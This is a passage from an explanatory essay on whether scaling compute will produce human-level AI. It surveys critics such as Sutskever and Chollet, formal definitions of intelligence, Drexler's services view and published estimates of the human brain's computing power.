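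Supporters of scaling can reply that a big enough training set will include the odd numbers. As the data grow, fewer situations fall outside them, and many failures that critics publicised have disappeared from later models. Larger datasets make a system more useful, but these improvements don't show that it has learned to go beyond its data. Developers have also moved some way towards Marcus's own remedy. Modern systems can use calculators and databases, or write and run short programs, and a program that copies even numbers will also copy odd ones. In those cases a symbolic tool solves the problem, and extra scale helps mainly by making the model better at using the tool.

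Ilya Sutskever's criticism has drawn more attention because he was OpenAI's chief scientist while it was scaling up its models. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a model that might do very well in a programming competition but fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

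Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and Sutskever expects that student to have the better career. He suspects that companies accidentally make the problem worse when they choose tasks for reinforcement learning, because they take ideas from the tests on which they want a new model to score well.

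Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people most of what they need to see and move, so they only seem to learn these skills quickly. He doubts that evolution explains how they learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn those quickly too, they probably have a better general method of learning, and a machine could have it as well. He told Patel that he had ideas about the method but could not discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

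Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an "age of research" and the next five years as an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". The supply of text for training is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Many people took this to mean that scaling was over. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), which reported on the interview, added his clarification two days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

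Sutskever has an interest in this conclusion. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and it can compete only if good ideas matter more than the biggest computers. He pointed out that the experiments behind the transformer used no more than 64 chips from 2017. Patel replied that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that people adopted it as results with more and more compute showed how well it worked. Sutskever agreed, and added that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly. McCarthy similarly granted in 1976 that building much more powerful machines might be the quickest way to find the missing ideas.

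### Learning after training

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists abilities that a panel of AI researchers found missing in 2025, including long-term planning, reasoning about cause and effect, a structured memory for past events, and continual learning, which means continuing to learn after training has ended.

Continual learning comes up most often. A released language model can use what a customer tells it during a conversation, but its parameters stay the same, and a new conversation starts from the same place. A new employee may be of little help in the first week and very good at the job after six months. Sutskever thinks this matters so much that he wants to change the goal. In his view a human being is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning more. He would aim for something like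 a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and can learn any job. (The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and defines intelligence itself by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.)

Developers have practical reasons for not letting systems keep learning after release. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, expected robot makers to do the training on big computers at the factory, under careful supervision, and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies work in much the same way. Each customer gets a fully trained system, which the company can test before release. If every copy kept learning, each would drift away from the tested version. A network that trains only on new material also tends to lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

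Extra compute can cover part of the gap. A model can keep notes on its work and read them at the start of each session, and a developer can retrain the model every few months on what its users did. Notes work well for facts, such as which suppliers pay late, but less well for skills, since a surgeon who reads good notes on an operation still needs to practise it. Nobody has settled how much of an ordinary job a model could learn from notes alone. If it could learn most of the job, the missing ability is largely a matter of having enough computation to read long notes. If it could learn very little, developers will need a way to change the model's parameters safely while it works.

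### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for its report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). Of those who answered, 76 per cent considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as being about scaling up large language models, but the report's wording covers every current approach.

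About a fifth of the survey's 475 respondents were students, 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19 per cent worked in corporate research, where most of the largest models are built. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose AI with a physical body, so the figure of 76 per cent may come from far fewer than 475 people. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8 per cent thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, which suggests that many of them shared Marcus's view.

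AAAI published the results in March 2025, before models reached gold-medal standard in mathematics, and some respondents may have changed their minds since. The question also does not cover how hard the missing ideas would be to find. A researcher who expects the last missing idea next year and one who expects to wait decades could both have answered "unlikely". McCarthy thought the need for new ideas made the date of human-level AI impossible to predict. LeCun is a little more willing to guess. He told his audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path.

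## The view that machines gain skills one by one and not general ability

LeCun, Marcus and Sutskever each name something that today's systems lack. Other critics argue that a growing list of things AI can do is poor evidence that human-level AI is near, because a machine can master one task after another without getting closer to general ability. They can still believe that compute brought the successes.

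### The first-step fallacy

In 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM programmed a computer to translate about sixty Russian sentences into English, and some people expected machine translation to be fully solved within five years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who also worked on translation, thought such optimism rested on what he called the first-step fallacy. Calling an early success a "first step" assumes that there is a last step and that the same path leads to it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. The climber would make steady, measurable progress, but only up to the top of the hill.

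Translation is a fair test of the argument because the outcome is now known. In 1960 Bar-Hillel gave the example of a boy who finds his toy box, followed by the sentence "the box was in the pen", which he believed no program could translate correctly. A reader knows that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a machine all the knowledge of that kind it would need. The programs of his day, which relied on dictionaries and grammar rules, never led to good translation, but language models, which work on quite different principles, handle the sentence easily.

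Bar-Hillel was right that the early programs would not lead to good translation, but wrong that machines could never achieve it. Dreyfus similarly overreached in 2012 when he wrote that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. Pointing out the fallacy removes one argument for optimism, but it doesn't show that a particular method will fail. To show that, a critic would need to know how the skills machines already have are related to the ones they lack.

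### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that matching a one-year-old's perception and movement was difficult or impossible. Brooks and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made the same observation in the 1980s, but it is named after Moravec.

His explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been refining animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has barely begun to improve it. People are therefore very good at crossing a crowded room, which takes no conscious effort, but slow at long division. An engineer who wants to copy a skill has to reproduce whatever evolution developed for it, and how hard the skill feels is a poor guide to how much that is.

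The paradox describes AI up to the 1990s well, but it has fit less consistently since. Robot hands still lag behind human ones, which is consistent with the paradox. But recognising faces is an ancient skill too, and neural networks did it about as well as people by the mid-2010s, years before any machine could compete at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox mostly reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, attract little attention, so people remember the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

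Many definitions of AGI leave out physical work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical skills can be separated so cleanly. For example, a surveyor inspecting a damp wall works out what is wrong partly by pressing and tapping it, and uses each result to decide where to tap next. If Mitchell is right, a system that can write the surveyor's report has not mastered all the reasoning in the job, because some of that reasoning depends on touching the wall.

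### Two ways to buy a skill

People drew the wrong conclusion from computer chess because they judged the machine as they would judge a person. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed what chess demands of human players, including planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed that a champion program would need these too. Deep Blue reached that level without most of them. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explained why skill at chess shows general ability in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have a general ability to learn, which could also have been used to learn something else. A program built only for chess can take shortcuts that are useless elsewhere, and Chollet saw "no clear path from the specific to the general".

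Chollet argued that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like in two ways. They can build in knowledge. For example, an engineer can study one type of IQ puzzle and write a program that solves it perfectly, but the intelligence was the engineer's. Or they can supply training data. Chollet's example was a lookup table that stores situations from a video game with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With enough stored situations, it will play any such game well but be no better prepared for a different game.

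He thought much of the celebrated work in AI followed this pattern. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top professionals. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet also noted that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had not been put to use outside board games. DeepMind changed that in 2022, when it adapted AlphaZero to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices, although its researchers first had to recast the problem as a game.

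### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. For a single task, the central part of his formula is a ratio:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He defined all three in terms of the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough, which he treated as the solution:

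- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant, new information the system receives during training, relative to the length of the solution. If a slow learner has to receive the same lesson ten times, Chollet counts it each time, so the total can exceed 1.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing if one has both the system's starting state and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. It runs from 0 to 1.

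Chollet illustrated the last of these with points on a line. A program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that kept both examples and copied the nearer one would have got it right. To handle new cases well, a program may therefore need to keep more than the simplest summary of the old ones.

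Suppose three programs play a new card game equally well and would therefore get the same benchmark score. Program A reached that standard after 50 practice games and Program B after 5,000. Program C never practised, because a programmer wrote the whole strategy into it. The figures below are invented to show how the ratio separates the programs.

| Program | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Ratio |
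|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50 games | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| B, 5,000 games | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| C, strategy built in | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A comes out five times as intelligent as B on this task because it needed much less information to reach the same standard. C scores zero because it started with everything the task required. B's ratio is probably too high in this example, since its 5,000 games would have covered more of the situations it later met and so lowered its generalisation difficulty. The full formula multiplies the ratio by the skill level and by the value people place on the task, then averages over the different courses of training the system might have had, and finally over a chosen range of tasks.

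Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Chollet recommended tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, and that require only what people seem to know from birth, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to count small numbers. He followed these recommendations when he built ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Frontier models now solve nearly all the original puzzles.

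By Chollet's measure, a language model trained on most of the internet deserves little credit for answering questions about law or medicine, because its training included so much relevant information. That seems right if we want to know how well the model would learn something new, but an employer who needs a contract checked cares about the skill, not how the model acquired it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one.

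His judgement of the technology has held up less well than his definition. In 2019 he thought that deep learning systems could cope only with situations close to their training data, though he allowed that later work might show otherwise. A year later, GPT-3 could learn tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Its training text may have contained similar tasks, but when the training data is so broad, it is hard to tell which tasks count as close to it.

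### One number for every agent

The main alternative to Chollet's definition gives every possible agent a place on a single scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected dozens of definitions and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. (Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind.) They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

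- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
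- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a complicated polynomial produces the same four numbers and then 58.

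Under this formula, Deep Blue has very low intelligence. It gets a high reward at chess, but that environment has a tiny weight because the rules of chess take many bits to describe. Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter showed that a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would outrank it, because such an agent gains something in many simple environments. They therefore agree with Chollet that great skill at one task is not general ability.

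The formula makes intelligence a single quantity by adding up an agent's scores across all environments. Full reward in one environment with a 10-bit description contributes 2^(−10), or about a thousandth, and so does full reward in two environments with 11-bit descriptions. Success in one environment can therefore make up for failure in another, and any two agents, however different, have comparable totals.

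Chollet rejected this absolute scale and compared general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so their fitness could be given a general score, but even a very fit person would die on the surface of Venus. Human intelligence is also broad only within limits. People can find close to the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do badly when asked for the longest. He therefore thought that anyone measuring general ability must first specify which tasks count, and that for human-level AI these are the tasks that matter to people.

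### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Legg and Hutter acknowledged a weakness in their scale. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or strictly on the "reference machine" that runs it. In a language with a one-word command for the whole of chess, chess is a very simple environment, so the same Deep Blue scores as far more intelligent. Switching languages changes the length of each description by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of thirty bits changes an environment's weight in the score by a factor of about a billion.

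Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But in 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike found that with an unsuitable reference machine, the theoretically perfect agent scores close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

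A 2026 essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus uses the 2015 result as part of a broader objection that nobody has shown intelligence to be a quantity. It relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller ones, as a two-metre length consists of two one-metre lengths. Researchers have to establish this before they assign numbers, and Michell accused psychologists of skipping that step. An IQ score shows how far someone is from a group's average, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. The essay compares this to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

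The usual reply goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He inferred a common factor, now called *g*. But Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that the same pattern would appear without a common factor if separate abilities helped each other develop.

This is a serious problem for Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, and for the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of successive GPT models to a preschooler, a primary-school pupil and a clever teenager. Both assume a scale with meaningful distances. The view that computing power sets the pace of progress does not require such a scale. Its supporters can use success rates, which are ordinary numbers. They can say that more compute raises the rate on each task, and that a system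 is at human level once the rate is high enough on nearly all of them. They would still have to show that the improvement extends to untested tasks.

### Many services instead of one agent

Even if machines only gain separate skills, they might eventually have enough of them to do all human work. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited range of tasks, such as translating text or designing a part. He did not think anyone needed to combine these abilities in a single agent with goals of its own.

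New tasks would keep appearing, so the collection must be able to grow. Drexler answered that research and development is itself a set of tasks, which AI can also take over. If a customer wanted translations from a language that no existing service covers, one service could gather recordings and texts, another could train a model on them, and a third could test the result before adding it to the collection. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler states that automated service development is general intelligence.

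That statement is also a large concession, because a set of services that can build a new service for any task has general ability, even if no single part has it. Drexler's main disagreement with people who expect AGI is about where that ability would be located. His arrangement works better for some jobs than others. A translation agency can wait a week for a new service, but a nurse on a ward may face several unfamiliar problems in an hour and cannot wait for someone to develop a separate system for each.

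In 2023, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise and write code. He accepted that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that one general system would be too complex to build. He still thought his framework fitted the facts, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions.

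### Rising water and shared abilities

Moravec also expected machines to overtake people at one skill after another, but he did not think this would prevent them from gaining general ability. He pictured machine ability as a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with the ancient abilities in his paradox as the peaks. Computers take longest to reach these because evolution has refined them most. In 1998, he expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century.

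Moravec expected machines to reach human-level performance across all tasks because a computer is a universal machine, which can carry out any task if it has the right program. People, by contrast, are good at what long mattered for survival and bad at things far removed from it. In *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one specialised for the task. Deep Blue's special chips made it worth 3 million MIPS at chess, while its general-purpose power was only 1,000 MIPS. But the owner of a universal machine can reprogram it when the task changes, instead of having to replace it like a specialised one.

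The weak point in this argument is that universal hardware, which can run any program, does not come with a program for every task, so faster chips alone need not improve performance on every task. Gwern's case for scaling could address this weakness, since he argues that sufficiently varied training pushes a network towards general methods. For instance, a model that has to predict novels, court judgments and office emails can do all three better if it keeps track of what each person knows, and one method for doing this takes up less of the network than three separate ones.

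This is also the best answer to Chollet's lookup table. The table works only when developers can cover nearly every situation in advance, which is possible for a video game but not for everything people write about. A supporter of Chollet can reply that shared methods may still be limited to the kinds of task found in the training data. A model could then have thousands of skills that support each other but no good way to learn one unlike them.

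### A task nobody trained for

Suppose someone invents a board game with rules unlike those of any existing game, keeps it secret from AI developers, and then gives a model the rulebook and ten practice games.

If machines gain skills one by one, a model should play a newly invented game badly, however well it plays chess or Go. Once developers hear about the game, they may soon train a model that beats everyone, but that model should be no better at the next invented game. If broad training produces shared abilities, a model should play tolerably from the start. Later models with more compute and more varied training should play better still and need fewer practice games, even if nobody has trained them on anything like the game.

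Under Drexler's framework, a collection of services could produce a competent player for the new game, though not necessarily on the first attempt, and would need less and less human help as AI takes over more of the development work. Moravec's account suggests that the result depends mainly on how much computation the game requires, so AI would take longer to master a game that relies on eyesight and quick hands than one that relies on calculation.

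A series of games, each stranger than the last, would test these views better than one game. A good result in one game would not decide between them, because that game might resemble an old one in a way its inventor missed. If larger models improve at the familiar games but not at the strangest, Chollet's worry is justified. If they also improve at the strangest games without training on such games, they are gaining something more general than a list of skills.

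## How much computation the human brain performs

Researchers estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, because the brain does not run instructions and its speed can't be measured directly in operations per second. They scale up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, count the signals between brain cells, calculate an upper limit from the brain's energy use, or look at how quickly information moves within it.

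Published estimates of the human brain's computation range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Much of that range comes from differences in what the computer is meant to do. A machine that does the same jobs as a person needs far less computation than a molecule-by-molecule copy of a particular person's brain.

### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec based his 1998 estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. According to Moravec, the retina has about 100 million nerve cells and sends its output to the brain along a million fibres. Each fibre carries information about one small patch of the image, such as the presence of an edge or movement. The retina seems to process about ten images a second.

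Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take:

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina by volume, so matching the whole brain would take:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

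Moravec's estimate allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions a second. He admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each neuron.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the weakest step in Moravec's estimate. The brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons gives 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure. He also underestimated the retina's area, giving it as less than a square centimetre. An eyeball is about 24 millimetres across and the retina lines well over half of the inside, so its area is about ten square centimetres. If the rest of his figures stand, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate drops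 to 3 million MIPS.

Other errors could make the figure too low. The retina may do more than detect edges and movement, and the rest of the brain also has to learn and remember, which may take more computation per cubic centimetre.

### The 1976 estimate

Moravec had tried a similar calculation 22 years earlier, in his 1976 essay. He assumed that the visual part of the brain was a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation on an image. At ten images a second, it would perform 10,000 such operations every second, each covering a million points. Stanford's PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one of these operations, so matching human vision would take 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s. He reduced this to 100,000 because a programmable computer can skip operations that a given picture doesn't need. A PDP-10 ran at no more than about a million instructions per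 second, so his figure for vision comes to roughly 10^11 instructions per second.

He also estimated the computing power of the whole nervous system. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to switch a thousand times a second. That gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second, which he put at about a million times the maximum power of a PDP-10. This is equivalent to about 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his 1998 figure.

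The number of instructions needed to process one point of an image changed little between the 1976 and 1998 essays, falling from 160 to 100. The multiplier changed far more, from 1,000 for vision in 1976 to 100,000 for the whole brain in 1998. Better knowledge of vision programs would therefore do little to settle the estimate as long as nobody knows what multiplier to use.

### The chess check

Moravec tested his 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose 3 million MIPS at chess were about one thirtieth of that estimate. Kasparov and Deep Blue played about equally well. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at one thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, because the brain did not evolve for the game. He concluded that the match supported his estimate.

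This check is very weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got the figure of one thirtieth by dividing one of his numbers by the other. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, he would have got one three-hundredth, which sounds no less plausible.

The check also assumes that playing at Kasparov's level takes a fixed amount of computation. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster strength, running on a mobile phone. It examined about 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Repeating Moravec's check with the phone would give a very different efficiency for the same human brain.

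### Counting synapses and spikes

A more direct approach is to count the brain's signals. A neuron sends a signal by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There, the spike usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of that effect is the synapse's weight, which changes as the brain learns. A parameter in an artificial neural network is a simplified version of this weight.

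The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a well-known estimate of this kind in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil used a figure of 10^16 calculations per second for a machine that reproduces what the brain does, and 10^19 for one that simulates neurons closely enough to copy a particular person.

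Kurzweil's rate of 200 calculations per second per synapse is much higher than the rate at which neurons typically fire. Neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy, and most neurons are quiet most of the time. If each synapse receives an average of one spike a second and each spike takes one calculation, the total falls to 10^14 calculations per second. However, a simulation may have to do some work even when no spike arrives, so Kurzweil's rate isn't necessarily wrong.

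### How much detail to simulate

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked what it would take to emulate a brain, meaning to scan one and run a working copy on a computer. Their *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gave a separate figure for each level of biological detail:

- A network of simple spiking neurons would need about 10^18 FLOP/s.
- Dividing each neuron into many compartments and following the electrical currents through them would take 10^22.
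- Adding the concentrations of the chemicals inside the cells would take 10^25.
- Following the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43.

In an informal poll at a workshop, most participants expected the level of detail needed to simulate a brain to lie between the spiking network and the chemical concentrations. Even that range covers seven orders of magnitude in computing power.

Simulating a system in detail can take far more computation than reproducing what it does. The 6502, a processor used in home computers of the late 1970s, has about 3,500 transistors and runs a few hundred thousand instructions a second. A program that copies its instructions needs only a few operations for each one. A program that updates every transistor a million times a second produces the same results but needs at least 3.5 billion operations a second, roughly ten thousand times the chip's instruction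 rate. The higher estimates for the brain may include a similar amount of waste, but nobody knows how much, because nobody knows which details of the brain matter to what it does.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The fullest study of the question is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He grouped the evidence under four methods of estimating that number.

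**The mechanistic method** models the brain's workings in as much detail as its tasks require. The main calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the average rate at which spikes reach them, and then by the computation needed for each spike:

- Low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High end: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike is enough if all that matters is adding the synapse's weight to a running total. A hundred FLOPs per spike would allow for effects that depend on the synapse's recent activity.

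Neurons also communicate in ways this sum leaves out. Some release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, some have direct electrical connections, and other cells called glia may take part too. Many of these processes are slow, so a computer would need to update them only occasionally. But a neuron's branches may do complicated processing of their own before it fires. Carlsmith found reasons to think the true figure could be above or below his range, and he thought the reasons for a lower figure were stronger.

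**The functional method** is the one Moravec used with the retina. Carlsmith also applied it to the visual cortex, the region of the brain that interprets images, using networks that recognise objects. One such network, ResNet-152, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, so classifying ten a second takes about 10^11 FLOP/s. If, to take an invented figure for illustration, one per cent of the brain did only that job, the whole brain would come to 10^13 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex does much more than recognise objects. Carlsmith took his estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s was not much too low. Estimates based on some recent neural networks that imitate retinal cells were higher, but he considered them even weaker evidence.

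**The limit method** uses physics to set a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

This limits FLOP/s only if a computer doing the same tasks needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Carlsmith did not consider that step conclusive, partly because the principle sets no minimum energy for operations that erase nothing. He still thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the limit, and several of the experts he consulted were quite confident about that. The brain may also operate far below this limit. In 1976 Moravec calculated that it used about a hundred million times the minimum energy for the information he thought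 it processed.

**The communication method** compares how fast information travels between parts of the brain with how fast it travels inside computers. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly and had not checked the existing estimates.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He was estimating how much computation would be enough, so the minimum could be far below 10^15, but his estimate also leaves a substantial chance that 10^15 is too little. He acknowledged that he was not a neuroscientist and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards lower figures.

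### Why the methods disagree

The four methods measure different things. Landauer's principle gives an upper limit on the brain's computation but doesn't show how close the brain comes to it. An estimate based on counting spikes depends on how much computation each spike represents, and one scaled up from the eye depends on whether the rest of the brain resembles the eye. None of the methods directly gives the minimum computation needed to match the brain's performance, because the most efficient program for a task may work quite differently from both the brain and today's neural networks.

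Experts also start from different assumptions. Some begin with a simple model of the neuron that has had some success and ask for evidence that it needs more detail, while others begin with the full chemistry and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Neuroscience has too little data to prove either group wrong, so the starting point has a large effect on their estimates of the brain's computation.

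Researchers know little about how neurons compute, even in a tiny worm. *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Computers could easily handle 302 neurons, but researchers did not know what each neuron does with its inputs.

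More data might not be enough to understand how the brain processes information. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, the chip from the example above. Although they could observe and change everything inside it, the methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information.

### The estimates beside a current chip

The table compares the estimates with Nvidia's GB300, an AI chip introduced in 2025 that can perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

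| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | GB300 chips needed at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Human vision only | 10^11 | 1/50,000 |
| Moravec, 1976 | Neurons switching on and off | about 10^12 | 1/5,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 1/50 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Spikes through synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1/500 to 20 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Overall judgement of what probably suffices | 10^15 | 1/5 |
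| Kurzweil, 2005 | What the brain does | 10^16 | 2 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Calculations at every connection | 2 × 10^16 | 4 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 200 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Copy of a particular person | 10^19 | 2,000 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Ceiling from energy use | 7 × 10^21 | 1.4 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Currents in parts of neurons | 10^22 | 2 million |
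| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Chemical concentrations | 10^25 | 2 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2 × 10^27 |

The table includes different kinds of operations. Moravec counted computer instructions, Kurzweil counted "calculations", and the others counted FLOP. These differences could easily change a comparison by a factor of ten.

The precision of the numbers matters even more. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs Supercharge MoE AI, Boosting Performance Up to 10X* puts a rack of 72 GB200 chips, close relatives of the GB300, at 5.76 × 10^15 FLOP/s with single-precision (32-bit) numbers. That is 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s per chip, slightly below even Moravec's estimate for the brain. With 8-bit numbers, the same chip is about sixty times faster. The 8-bit speed is probably the fairer comparison, since brain signals are noisy and neural networks often work well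 with low-precision numbers.

### What FLOP/s leaves out

Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. He warned that real machines often reach these limits before they run out of processing power. For example, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the weights of its synapses. He lacked that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

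Moravec estimated the brain's memory as well as its speed. He assumed that 100 trillion synapses each store about one byte, which gives 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes. That is one byte for each instruction per second in his speed estimate, and he noted that computers had kept to about the same ratio since the 1940s.

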